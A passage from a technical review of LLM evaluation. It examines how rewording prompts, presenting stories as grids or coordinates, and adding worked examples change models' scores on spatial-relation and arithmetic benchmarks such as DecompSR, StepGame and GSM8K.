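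(The table gives o4-mini 0.65 on shuffled ten-hop stories in one row and a starting score of 0.52 in others, although those stories are also shuffled. The five demonstrations were in order for the last two rows and shuffled for the rest, which may explain the difference.)

Irrelevant sentences lowered o4-mini's score by 7 points at ten hops and 30 points at 50 hops, less than shuffling did. The useful sentences stayed in their original order, so the model could still follow the story from beginning to end if it skipped the irrelevant ones.

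Scores fell steeply when the direction words were invented, but the test was closer to a translation puzzle than a test of coping with new vocabulary. The model never saw a list of definitions. Each demonstration gave a story in the invented language and then the same story in English, and the model had to match them up. Each of the four main directions had two invented words. For example, both "writent" and "voure" meant right.

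Three of the 25 sentences in the printed demonstrations also contradict the rest. In one, "voure" stands for the six o'clock position, which is below. In another, the invented phrase means lower-left in all the other examples, but the English translation is "over". A careful solver could probably work out most of the vocabulary anyway, and o4-mini still got about half the one-hop questions right. It is unclear how much of the drop comes from these mistakes.

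McPheat and colleagues machine-translated the patterns into Hindi and Swedish and had native speakers correct the results. Hindi made little difference to o4-mini, but Swedish cut its one-hop score from 0.99 to 0.30. GPT-4o scored 0.82 on the same Swedish questions, so they can't be very hard to read.

On Swedish problems with five to ten hops, o4-mini scored between 0.05 and 0.10, below the guess rate. A model that misunderstood the sentences but always chose a direction should score slightly higher. o4-mini may have declined to answer, as reasoning models often did on DecompSR's long stories, or the extraction rule may have missed some of its answers.

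One Swedish demonstration is also wrong. Its last sentence says "upper left" where the English version says "lower left", so the correct answer would be "upper-left", but the demonstration gives "left". GPT-4o handled the same demonstration, so the error can't be the whole explanation. McPheat and colleagues ran o4-mini only once in Swedish, and a run with such an odd score should be repeated before anyone draws conclusions about the language.

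### Reading the sentences and combining them

McPheat and colleagues also tested reading separately from reasoning by having models translate each story into formal relations, which a logic solver then used to answer the question. GPT-4o got about 90% of the ten-hop questions right with the solver, compared with 21% when it answered directly. It could evidently read the sentences but had trouble combining the information in them.

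Translation becomes unreliable on long stories because, as with the moves in the Tower of Hanoi, one mistake usually makes the answer wrong. GPT-4o's accuracy with the solver fell to about 0.2 at 100 hops. The accuracy of a newer model, GPT-5.1, fell from about 0.8 at ten hops to 0.3 at 100.

Rewriting every sentence in the plainest possible English might prevent a few of GPT-4o's reading errors, but most of its errors on ten-hop questions came after the reading stage.

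### Relations under other names

*QSTRBench* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2026) reworded the rules of the problem instead of the story. It covers nine qualitative calculi, small sets of relations with fixed rules for combining them. The best-known spatial one, RCC-8, has eight relations between two regions. The regions may be separate, touching, partly overlapping or identical, or one may lie inside the other in various ways.

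Most of the 1,806 questions ask for a composition, which means working out how x and z can relate from how x relates to y and y relates to z. For example, if x lies inside y, and y is separate from z, then x and z must be separate. Often several relations are possible, and the model gets credit only if it lists all of them and no others. The remaining questions ask for the reverse of a relation, or for the relations that could come next if the regions moved or changed shape gradually.

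Cohn and Blackwell tested many descriptions of the relations, but only on o1 because of the cost. The table shows some of o1's scores on the 80 questions about RCC-8, averaged over three runs.

| How the prompt presents the eight relations | o1's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Names only, with no description | 0.81 |
| English descriptions, with the names swapped round | 0.80 |
| English descriptions, with names as words between x and y | 0.71 |
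| Logical formulas in LaTeX code | 0.65 |
| Drawings made of text characters, with invented names | 0.53 |

Most other styles made little difference. With only 80 questions, a gap of less than about 10 points may well be chance, but the score for the drawings is clearly lower. The model receives a drawing made of characters as a string of tokens and has to reconstruct the shapes before it can determine how they relate. The invented names also keep it from relying on what it learned about RCC-8 in training.

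More surprisingly, o1 did about as well with swapped names as it did with no description at all. For example, the prompt gave the familiar label for "separate" to partial overlap. The model seems to have followed the definitions in the prompt, even where they conflicted with its training data.

In QSTRBench, invented names generally had little effect on o1's accuracy. In RCC-22, a more detailed calculus with 22 relations, o1 did best with them. In DecompSR, by contrast, invented words lowered GPT-4o's score on one-hop questions by 62 points. QSTRBench defines each invented name in English, whereas the models in DecompSR had to infer the meanings from examples. The models and tasks differ too, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that unfamiliar words do much less harm when the prompt defines them.

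As with reworded instructions, a model can have similar accuracy on different versions of a problem but give different answers. Cohn and Blackwell compared o1's answers across words, symbols and invented names and found that it made different mistakes with each.

The benchmark happens to test rewording on a newer model, GPT-5.2. One of its other calculi, the nine-intersection model, has relations that match RCC-8's and combine in the same way, but it describes them with tables showing which parts of the two regions intersect. Each calculus has 64 compositions, so three runs gave 192 answers for each. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.2 made one mistake on RCC-8 and two on the nine-intersection model.

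The reasoning setting mattered far more than the wording. GPT-5 scored 0.90 on the whole benchmark, GPT-5.1 scored 0.22, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.89, or 0.92 with high reasoning effort. GPT-5.1 sets its own reasoning length, and in this test it averaged only 24 output tokens per question, compared with GPT-5's 4,149. Scores from these models at their default settings would therefore mostly reflect whether each model reasoned.

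### The same story as text, triples, coordinates or a grid

*Spatial Reasoning via Modality Switching Between Language and Symbolic Representations* (Rajpal, Premsri and Kordjamshidi, 2026) replaced the sentences instead of rewording them. It gave models the same stories from the corrected StepGame in several forms.

A triple reduces a sentence to two objects and a relation, such as "X, left, W". The model extracts the triples from the story. For the coordinate version, a logic program assigns each object a position so that all the triples hold. For the grid version, a Python program places the objects in rows and columns. A pruned grid keeps only the objects that the model selects as relevant to the question.

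The table gives accuracy in percent. The first three columns of figures average over one to ten hops.

| Form of the story | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.1, 10 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 44.7 | 67.0 | 74.3 | 58 |
| Triples | 42.1 | 60.6 | 64.5 | 39 |
| Coordinates | 73.7 | 75.6 | 87.0 | 78 |
| Full grid | 76.7 | 84.6 | 87.8 | 83 |
| Pruned grid | 86.7 | 84.1 | 88.1 | 84 |

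The higher scores on grids and coordinates mainly show how much easier the problem becomes once the relations have been combined, rather than that models understand grids better than sentences. The programs that produce these formats do the combining, so a model given a pruned grid only has to identify that one object is above and to the left of another, however many hops the original story had.

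Triples are the fairer test of wording because they simplify the sentences but leave the chaining to the model. All three models did worse with triples. Extraction mistakes can't be the main reason for GPT-5.1's 19-point drop at ten hops, since the grids also depend on extracted relations and the model scored 84% with grids. A bare list may lead a model to reason less carefully than a story does, but that is only a guess.

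On one-hop questions, a grid saves the model no chaining, so extraction mistakes lower its score. GPT-5.1 scored 99% on these questions from the text and 92% from either grid. Rajpal and colleagues found that grids built from the true relations were flawless on StepGame, so the errors in the models' own grids must have come from misreading the sentences.

The form of the story also changed the ranking. Llama scored 22 points below Qwen on the original text but almost 3 points above it on pruned grids. The text results are better for comparing how well the models reason about space, but the grid results may be more useful to someone building a navigation system that already has a map.

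Rajpal and colleagues also used ReSQ, a set of 610 yes-or-no questions about real scenes. People wrote the descriptions, so the set isn't synthetic, and no question needs more than two hops. GPT-5.1 scored 82.6% from the text and 85.4% from a full grid. The gain is much smaller than on StepGame, as one would expect when the grid can replace so little chaining.

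## When do worked examples in the prompt help, and when do they hurt?

Worked examples help most when a model would not otherwise give the kind of reply the evaluator wants. This is often true of base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, and of older or very small models. For newer instruction-tuned models, a clear instruction usually helps as much, and examples can lower the score. In the broadest test on a synthetic benchmark, adding three examples raised no model's accuracy by more than 2.3 points and lowered one model's by almost 20. Most of the other evidence comes from non-synthetic tasks, mainly school arithmetic.

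### What can an example tell the model?

In the second demonstration in the spatial prompt shown earlier, D is to the right of E, F is below D, and the answer to "What is the relation of F to E?" is "lower-right".

| What an example can convey | How this one does it | Could an instruction do it? |
|---|---|---|
| The task | A question about two objects follows a story | Yes |
| The allowed answers | The answer is "lower-right", not "south-east" | Yes, and a list covers all eight |
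| The answer format | The direction stands alone after "Answer:" | Yes |
| The length of reasoning | There is none | Only roughly |
| A method | There is none, but a worked answer could add up the offsets | Yes, though a method is often easier to show |

An example can also convey things the evaluator did not intend. If it gives an answer without any reasoning, a model that would have reasoned through the story may copy it and answer at once. If every example has a diagonal answer, the model may give diagonal answers more often.

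### The early experiments

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, tested eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, giving them no examples, one example or a few. The models' weights stayed fixed, so they could learn from the examples only by reading the prompt. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) shows the results averaged over 42 benchmarks. Accuracy rose with model size in all three settings, but faster with a few examples than with none.

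In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) changed only the order of the examples. They took four labelled snippets from film reviews, two positive and two negative, and tried all 24 orders on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of various sizes. A model classified more than 85% of new reviews correctly with some orders but only about 50% with others, usually because it gave most reviews the same label.

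An order of examples that worked well for one model often worked poorly for another. One order scored 88.7% with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next size down. The scores for the 24 orders had a rank correlation of only 0.05 between the GPT-3 models with 2.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Testing two of these models with the same fixed order could easily have reversed the comparison between them.

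The largest GPT-3 was much steadier on film reviews, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, compared with 10.7 for the 2.7-billion-parameter version. But the largest model's standard deviation was still 7.3 points when telling subjective sentences from objective ones. *Order Matters* (2025), which compares the effect of choosing examples with that of ordering them, also found it hard to identify orders that work well everywhere.

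Lu and colleagues used the lopsided predictions to pick better orders without any labelled test data. They had the model write new reviews, classified these under every order, and preferred the orders with the highest entropy,

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of reviews that received each label. An even split between two labels gives an entropy of 0.69, and a 95–5 split gives 0.20. Over 11 classification tasks, the method improved performance by 13% in relative terms. However, it favours orders that spread the predictions evenly, so like batch calibration it can go wrong when some answers are much more common than others.

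In 2022, researchers began to put reasoning into the examples. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes the change as replacing input-output pairs with triples of input, chain of thought and output. In one example, the problem is to find how many trees workers planted in a grove that had 15 trees before and 21 afterwards. The worked answer shows the subtraction, 21 − 15, before the final answer, 6.

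In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) report that Google's PaLM 540B set a new record on GSM8K when given eight examples that included reasoning. It beat a version of GPT-3 that was trained on the task and used a separate model to check its answers. They also found gains on common-sense and symbolic tasks, provided the model was large enough. Kojima and colleagues (2022) showed that the instruction "Let's think step by step" could prompt a model to reason without any examples.

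An early study found that examples can raise scores even when their answers are random. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested six language models, each with two scoring methods, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, none of which is a synthetic reasoning benchmark. When they replaced the correct labels in 16-example prompts with random ones, scores fell by 0 to 5 points and usually stayed well above the scores without examples.

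Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most cases, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points with the usual scoring method. The examples seem to have helped mainly by showing the models what the inputs and labels looked like.

But this only works if the model can already do the task. Most language models can tell a positive review from a negative one, so the examples only need to show that the labels are "positive" and "negative". In DecompSR, the examples were the model's only source for the meanings of the invented direction words, so it could not have learned them from random translations.

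### A scoring fault that favoured examples

By 2025, most new models had learned step-by-step reasoning during training. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether worked examples still improved these models' mathematics, and found a fault in the usual scoring of GSM8K.

Evaluation tools such as OpenCompass take the last number in a reply as the model's answer. Without examples, models often put the answer in a LaTeX box and then mention another number. In one reply, the model boxed the correct answer, 6, but the tool extracted 12. Examples that ended with "So the answer is 6" led models to finish with the answer, which raised scores even if the reasoning was no better.

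Cheng and colleagues tested what the examples contributed under this faulty rule by replacing more and more of their text with "xxx". Scores fell at each stage. Examples that kept only the phrase "So the answer is" and the answer still helped, but completely blank ones raised scores no higher than having no examples.

When Cheng and colleagues read the answer from the box instead, the zero-shot score beat every few-shot score. The comparison was uneven because they made this correction only for the zero-shot replies. They then applied it to all prompts and tried seven ways of choosing eight examples, including by similarity to the question, by number of reasoning steps and at random. Few-shot scores were mostly equal to or below the zero-shot ones. The occasional gains on GSM8K were around 0.2 points, or about three of its 1,319 questions. On the harder MATH benchmark, nearly every set of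 examples lowered the score.

These zero-shot prompts still told the model to reason step by step and to put its answer in a box. The experiment therefore shows only that examples add little to a good instruction, not that they convey nothing.

Examples did help some models under the corrected rule. LLaMA-2 7B and the first Qwen 7B, both from 2023, scored significantly higher with them, as did the recent but very small Llama 3.2 1B. Cheng and colleagues suggest that these models need to be shown the intermediate steps because they can't easily produce them on their own. If so, the 2022 results were sound for the models of the time.

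Cheng and colleagues also conclude that strong models make little use of the examples, partly because the models' attention weights on them are low, but their error counts suggest that the examples do affect the answers. Llama 3.1 8B got 183 GSM8K questions wrong without examples and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 questions were wrong both times. Adding the examples changed whether the answer was right on about 14% of the questions. Random sampling can't explain this, because the model always picked its most probable token. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, as they often do when instructions are reworded.

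### One example, a few, or many?

Min and colleagues found that scores rose little beyond eight examples. Lu and colleagues saw performance keep improving as they added more, up to 64 in some cases, but the order of the examples still made a large difference. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* that part of such an improvement can come from how answers are marked.

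Three models received between 1 and 16 random examples from GSM8K's training set, with no explanation of the answer format. The same solutions were marked in two ways. A fixed rule looked for four hash signs followed by a number, as in the examples. Separately, the model was asked to state its final answer as a single number. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent.

| Examples | Correct, fixed rule | No valid answer, fixed rule | Correct, model asked for its answer |
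|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 96.5 | 86.9 |
| 2 | 14.7 | 82.4 | 85.8 |
| 4 | 52.8 | 39.9 | 87.6 |
| 8 | 72.9 | 16.1 | 86.4 |
| 16 | 81.1 | 4.6 | 84.5 |

The model's solutions were slightly worse with 16 examples than with one, though an evaluator who saw only the fixed-rule scores would think that 16 examples had taught the model arithmetic. With one example, adding a sentence about the answer format raised the fixed-rule score from 3.0% to 83.3%.

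Pushkin and colleagues also tried examples that each model had written itself. They had the model solve the training problems after the opening "Let's think step by step" and kept the solutions with correct final answers. The table gives the best score over all numbers of examples, which slightly inflates the scores in the two columns with examples.

| Model | Problem only | "Let's think step by step" | Best with benchmark's examples | Best with model's own examples |
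|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 | 91.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 | 84.4 |

Mathstral, which specialises in mathematics, lost almost 10 points with the benchmark's examples but did well with its own. Both kinds came from the same set of problems, so the difference probably comes from how the solutions are written. Pushkin and colleagues describe a trade-off between guidance and distraction, in which an example shows the model how to proceed but also makes it imitate an unfamiliar style while solving the problem. Llama, a general-purpose model, often stated an answer before working it out, so it still needed guidance. A five-word instruction gave it about as much guidance as the benchmark's examples did.

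The benchmark's examples lower Qwen's score less than the paper suggests. The text says Qwen never scored above 83.4% with these examples, but the table includes a score of 87.6%, only 1 point below the score with no examples.

These studies provide little evidence about prompts with hundreds of examples. Modern models can process prompts that long, but extra StepGame or GSM8K examples would mostly repeat a task and format that the model has already recognised. Large sets seem more promising when the examples contain something new to the model, such as an invented vocabulary.

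### Why can examples hurt reasoning models?

DeepSeek evaluates its reasoning models without examples, and OpenAI advises against chain-of-thought prompts for its own. One possible reason is that the usual examples contain simpler reasoning than these models produce by themselves. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Harm to Help* with much better examples.

In one study, researchers gave five open reasoning models problems from GPQA Diamond and from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students. For each problem, they searched a collection of 114,000 problems for the most similar ones and put up to three in the prompt, with full reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy fell for all five models on both benchmarks, and it fell further as they added examples. On AIME, it fell by roughly 6 to 16 points with one example and by up to 35 with three. On GPQA, the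 losses were 1 to 5 points with one example and 4 to 8 with three.

Two of the models had trained on traces written by DeepSeek-R1, so the examples were in a style they had trained on. Imitating an unfamiliar style is therefore unlikely to explain these losses.

Wang and colleagues offer two explanations and illustrate each with a case. The first is that a model treats a question that resembles the worked example as the same problem and copies the example's steps. In the first case, the example and the question both involve the digits 1 to 8. The example splits the digits into two groups that each add up to about 18. The question asks about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, and the model concludes that the digits in odd positions and the digits in even positions each add up to 18.

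That conclusion happens to be correct. For a number to be divisible by 11, the two sums must differ by a multiple of 11. The eight digits add up to 36, so the difference must also be even, which leaves 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would require sums of 29 and 7, but any four of these digits add up to at least 10. The model may well have copied the step, but that can't have caused a wrong answer.

The second explanation, that the model fails to carry over a useful method, has a stronger case. The example turns a rule about neighbours into an explicit list of forbidden pairs. The question forbids choosing a chair if both its neighbours are also chosen, so the model should have listed forbidden triples. Instead, it applied a stricter rule that no two neighbouring chairs could be chosen.

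Examples could do harm while the model reasons or when it states its answer. If x is the question, D the examples, z the reasoning trace and y the answer, then

P(z, y | x, D) = P(z | x, D) × P(y | x, z, D)

Wang and colleagues deleted the examples after the model had finished reasoning but before it answered. Accuracy improved but stayed below the zero-shot score, so the examples must lower accuracy partly by affecting the reasoning. Neither result shows that the content of the examples is responsible, because three long traces also make the prompt much longer, and Cheng and colleagues cite evidence that longer inputs can weaken reasoning. Testing unrelated text of the same length would help separate the effect of content from that of length.

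The proposed remedy, Insight-to-Solve, has the model compare the two questions, note which parts of the example's method should carry over, and then solve the problem using only those notes, without the example in view. An extended version has the model criticise and revise its reasoning several times. On AIME, the extended version raised scores from 42.0% to 51.3% for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and from 50.0% to 60.0% for a 14-billion-parameter one.

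The remedy also uses far more computation than a single answer. With a roughly similar number of calls, a majority vote over 32 separate attempts scored 52.0% and 62.0% on the same problems. The remedy avoids the harm, but a researcher who can run the extra calls may do just as well without examples.

### A test on synthetic questions

*LogiNumSynth* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest test of examples on synthetic questions. Its program creates fictional people with numerical attributes, such as a "cold" value of 4, and rules that derive new values from old ones, such as setting one attribute to three times another, minus nine. The program works backwards from the question to build a chain of rules, computes the answer and adds irrelevant facts. It then writes everything in English using sentence patterns, and a language model polishes the sentences.

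There are four sets of 500 questions. The chains have 1 to 3 steps in the easy-logic sets and 4 to 6 in the hard-logic sets. The hard-logic sets also have more conditions per rule. The numbers range from 1 to 10 in the easy-arithmetic sets and from −100 to 100 in the hard-arithmetic sets. Liu and colleagues tested 29 models with no examples and with three. The table shows some of the results, in percent, averaged over the four sets.

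| Model | No examples | Three examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 96.4 | 96.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.6 | 95.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.4 | 77.8 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 84.0 | 84.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.0 | 79.8 |
| GPT-4o | 67.3 | 69.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61.9 | 42.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 27.6 | 10.8 |

In tests by Liu and colleagues, examples hurt some models much more than they helped any. The paper concludes that examples generally have little effect, with some models improving and others declining. Fourteen models improved and 15 declined, but the largest gain was 2.3 points, which could be chance, while seven models lost 5 points or more. Examples also changed the ranking. DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than Qwen3-32B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus without examples and lower than both with them.

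These results do not match the losses Wang and colleagues found for reasoning models. GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1 already scored close to 100%, so examples could not raise their scores much, but they did not lower them either. Both models are larger than those Wang and colleagues tested. The examples also came from the same generator as the questions, whereas Wang and colleagues used long traces picked for their resemblance to a particular problem.

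Worked examples can help on some questions and hurt on others, even when the average score barely changes. Qwen3-8B averaged 48.6% with no examples and 48.4% with five. Its score rose from 60.8% to 81.6% on questions with easy logic and hard arithmetic, but fell from 31.4% to 12.8% on those with hard logic and easy arithmetic. The number of examples also affected scores, but without any clear pattern. With one example, the model averaged only 38.0%.

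Difficulty affected other models differently. GPT-4o gained 9 points on hard logic with easy arithmetic and lost slightly on both easy-logic sets. Qwen2.5-14B lost 44 points on easy logic with hard arithmetic but only 1 point on hard logic with easy arithmetic. Perhaps the examples led Qwen to write fewer steps, which would matter little for 3 × 4 + 2 but a lot for sums with two-digit numbers. Comparing the lengths of its replies would test this.

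Even the zero-shot prompt contains a short sample of the required summary, so the models had already seen the format. That may be one reason three full examples added so little. The sample as printed is also wrong, because its last step gives a value of 15 but its answer line gives 37.

### Base models

Base models have learned to continue text, so an example affects them more directly than it does instruction-following models. If the prompt contains a long, careful solution, a base model will probably answer the next question with another one.

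Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a new open base model, found that reasoning scores were particularly sensitive to the quality and length of the demonstrations. On MATH-500, longer worked solutions generally raised scores, though the gain varied by model. For standard reasoning benchmarks, Yandex chose demonstrations that worked consistently well across several models, which is fairer than choosing the ones that suit its own model.

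On harder problems, the examples can keep the model's reasoning too short. Yandex therefore gives none for these problems and lets the model decide how long to reason. The table compares the two approaches by accuracy, in percent, on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

| Base model | One example | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B | 50.5 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 50.4 | 51.9 |
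| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 50.4 | 34.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.1 | Not reported |

The first three models are practically tied with one example but up to 26 points apart without any. Yandex left DeepSeek's model out of the zero-shot comparison because its scores stayed close to zero in every setting tried. The sampling temperature also differs between the two columns (0 with the example and 1 without), so the example may not account for the whole change.

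The differences probably reflect each model's training data. AliceAI's last training stage included 280 billion tokens aimed at reasoning and tool use. It counts as a base model because it had no instruction training afterwards, but it was already trained on many long solutions.

Base models make many formatting errors and vary from one attempt to the next, so for most of the hard benchmarks Yandex reports pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with independent probability p, then

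pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@8 counts a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds. It shows whether a model can solve a problem at all, but it can hide differences in reliability, since a model that solves a problem one time in ten has a 57% chance of passing. AliceAI leads Qwen3.5 by 8.5 points on a single zero-shot attempt at LiveCodeBench but by only 0.8 points at pass@8.

### Does the mix of answers matter?

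A model may learn from the examples that some answers are more likely than others. Manik and Wang (2026), in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, found an extreme case in TruthfulQA, a non-synthetic multiple-choice test of common misconceptions. In their original version, the correct answer was option A in all 500 questions, so any examples in the same format would have taught the model to answer "A" and score 100%.

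After the options were shuffled and the correct answers in the examples were balanced across the letters, always choosing A scored only 23.8%. Gemma-4-26B-A4B achieved the best result on the corrected test, 69.8%, with examples in the prompt. Averaged over four non-synthetic benchmarks, however, the same model scored highest without examples, at 77.6%.

Balancing the answers is harder on spatial questions. With eight directions and five examples, at least three directions never appear as answers. A set that covered all eight equally would still misrepresent long StepGame stories, where most answers are diagonal. Min and colleagues found that random labels did less harm when their proportions matched the real data, so matching the true proportions may be better than showing every answer equally often. An evaluator can also vary the examples between questions, so that no single mix affects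 the whole score.

### Does the reasoning in an example have to be correct?

The content of worked examples seems to matter little for strong models on familiar tasks. Cheng and colleagues replaced half the words in their worked solutions with "XXX", shuffled the words, or blanked them all out. In most settings, the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters hardly fell. Even the unaltered examples had not helped these models much under the corrected scoring rule.

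But a model can easily detect that shuffled words are nonsense. A fluent solution with one wrong step could be more harmful, because it has no obvious sign that the model should disregard it. Pushkin and colleagues came closer to testing this when they filtered out the models' own solutions that reached the right answer by incomplete reasoning, and cut off any text after the solution. These changes affected accuracy by at most 0.6 points for examples written after "Let's think step by step". Only Llama's free-form examples, which were the most likely to have such faults, gave a consistent benefit, of up to 2.2 points, after the changes.

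All of these examples had correct final answers. Min and colleagues instead gave GPT-J, an open model from 2021, examples that all had wrong labels. Its score fell by nearly 10 points on classification but hardly fell on multiple-choice questions. Wrong examples should do the most damage when the model can get the information only from them, as with the contradictory translations in DecompSR's invented language.

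## What do examples do to scores on spatial relation questions?

The effect of examples on spatial relation scores depends mostly on the model and on whether the examples show working. Examples that give only the answer have raised scores by as much as 18 points and lowered them by as much as 32, and in two studies they reversed the ranking of two models. Examples that work out the answer step by step raised GPT-4's accuracy on ten-hop questions from under 30% to over 70%, but they hardly changed GPT-5's accuracy when it could reason before answering. All of these tests use synthetic questions from StepGame or DecompSR.

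### Does the mix of hop counts matter?

In an early comparison, Li and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on their corrected version of StepGame with three sets of examples. The first set had five examples, with 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 hops. The second had ten examples, one for each hop count, and the third had five examples with the same hop count as the question. None of the examples showed reasoning steps.

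The three sets produced similar scores, and none was best at every hop count. The mixed set of five beat the set of ten at almost every hop count. Li and colleagues suggest that a wider range of hop counts may help, but both sets range from one hop to ten. The shorter prompt could also explain the difference. So could the particular examples, because the researchers tried only one set of each kind.

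Each score comes from 100 questions, according to Li's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Benchmarking and Enhancing Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which extends the 2024 paper. At an accuracy of 30%, the standard error is 4.6 points, so chance could account for many of the gaps. Li and colleagues also varied the number of test questions. As the hop count increased, accuracy fell steadily when they used 1,000 questions but sometimes rose when they used 30, where the standard error is above 8 points.

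Ten-hop examples gave no clear advantage on ten-hop questions. An example that gives only a long story and the answer "lower-right" does not show how to chain ten relations. It mainly shows what an answer looks like, and a one-hop example does that just as well.

### Examples that keep track of coordinates

Examples with written reasoning did not reliably help at first. Li and colleagues report that in 2023 Yang, Ishay and Lee found chain-of-thought prompting gave no consistent improvement on StepGame and could lower accuracy on questions with many hops. The suggested reason was that a longer chain of reasoning has more steps that can go wrong.

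The design of the examples may also have been at fault. One example question is how W relates to E. The worked answer lists the four relations that lead from W through M, Q and O to E, then gives the result, "lower-right". This shows how to find the chain of relations but doesn't explain how to combine them.

Li and colleagues rewrote the same example so that it keeps a running position. W starts at (0, 0), and each link adds one offset:

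| Object | Offset from the previous object | Position |
|---|---|---|
| W | – | (0, 0) |
| M | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Q | (−1, 1) | (−2, 2) |
| O | (−1, 0) | (−3, 2) |
| E | (−1, −1) | (−4, 1) |

E ends up to the upper-left of W, so W is to the lower-right of E. Each step is now a small sum, and the model can read the running total from its own text instead of recomputing it.

With these examples, GPT-4's accuracy at ten hops rose from 25% to 65%. GPT-4 answered only 20 questions at each hop count, so this is a rise from 5 correct answers to 13. The 95% confidence interval for the second score is about 43% to 82%. The improvement is unlikely to be chance, but its size is very uncertain.

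The instructions changed along with the examples. The coordinate prompt lists the offset for every direction and includes an instruction to treat the objects as points on a grid, while the prompt with answer-only examples has neither. Adding those lines to the answer-only prompt would show how much of the gain came from the examples.

### Adding a tree search

Even with the coordinate examples, the model still has to find the chain. If it follows the wrong branch of the story, it may reach a dead end and conclude that the two objects have no stated connection. To prevent this, Li and colleagues added a tree search, a form of tree-of-thoughts prompting.

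GPT-4 first lists the pair of objects that each sentence connects. Starting from one of the queried objects, it proposes next links. It then rates whether each partial chain can reach the other queried object as "sure", "likely" or "impossible". The program keeps the three best chains and repeats the process until one reaches that object. The finished chain then goes into the coordinate prompt. Each stage has its own examples.

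With the search, GPT-4 got 19 of the 20 ten-hop questions right, or 95%. Li later repeated the experiment with 100 questions per hop count and more models. The table shows percent accuracy at ten hops.

| Model | Questions | Answer-only examples | Coordinate examples | Coordinates and tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2024 paper | 20 | 25 | 65 | 95 |
| GPT-4, 2025 thesis | 100 | 29 | 72 | 89 |
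| GPT-4o | 100 | 29 | 81 | 84 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100 | 22 | 29 | 33 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100 | 3 | 22 | 28 |
| Llama 2 7B | 100 | 7 | 14 | 13 |

The larger test confirms the gains for GPT-4. Weaker models gained much less, and Llama 2 stayed close to the 11% expected from guessing in every column. Examples that show working can lower a weak model's score on easy questions. At two hops, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 50% with answer-only examples and 34% with coordinate examples. The smaller models often misread a sentence or converted the final coordinates to the wrong direction, and a longer worked answer gives them more chances to make these mistakes.

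The kind of example also affects which model scores higher. Averaged over questions with three to ten hops, GPT-4o led GPT-4 by 3 points with answer-only examples and by 7 with coordinate examples, but trailed by 2 with the tree search. The 2-point gap could be chance, but GPT-4o's 7-point lead clearly disappeared. In the cases Li prints, both models received chains that GPT-4 had built. GPT-4 usually followed the chain, while GPT-4o sometimes ignored it and searched the story again. Searching again helps when the supplied chain is wrong, but in one case GPT-4o started from the wrong object.

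Claude 3.5 Haiku often did not follow the format of the answer-only examples, and instead began with a phrase such as "Let me solve this systematically" and reasoned through the story. Its score in the answer-only column therefore includes many answers given after written reasoning, whereas the other models answered at once.

The search also needs many more model calls than a single worked answer. Neither study compares it with a majority vote over the same number of attempts, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the search method rather than the extra computation.

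### Zero or five examples on DecompSR

McPheat and colleagues provide the clearest case of examples changing a comparison between models. They tested three models on DecompSR with no examples and with five answer-only examples, using the same 200 questions for each hop count. The stories were shuffled and contained no irrelevant sentences.

| Hops | GPT-4o, none | GPT-4o, five | o1, none | o1, five | Llama 3 70B, none | Llama 3 70B, five |
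|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

On six-hop questions, o1 leads GPT-4o by 18 points without examples but trails it by 17 with five examples. An evaluator who used only the five-example prompt would conclude that o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, was worse at spatial reasoning than GPT-4o.

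The 30-point drop for o1 is far too large to be due to chance, since with 200 questions the difference between its two scores has a standard error of about 4 points. Three runs with five examples averaged 0.12, close to the 0.10 in the table. The order of the two models also reverses at five hops. At eight hops and above, o1 scored lower than GPT-4o even without examples.

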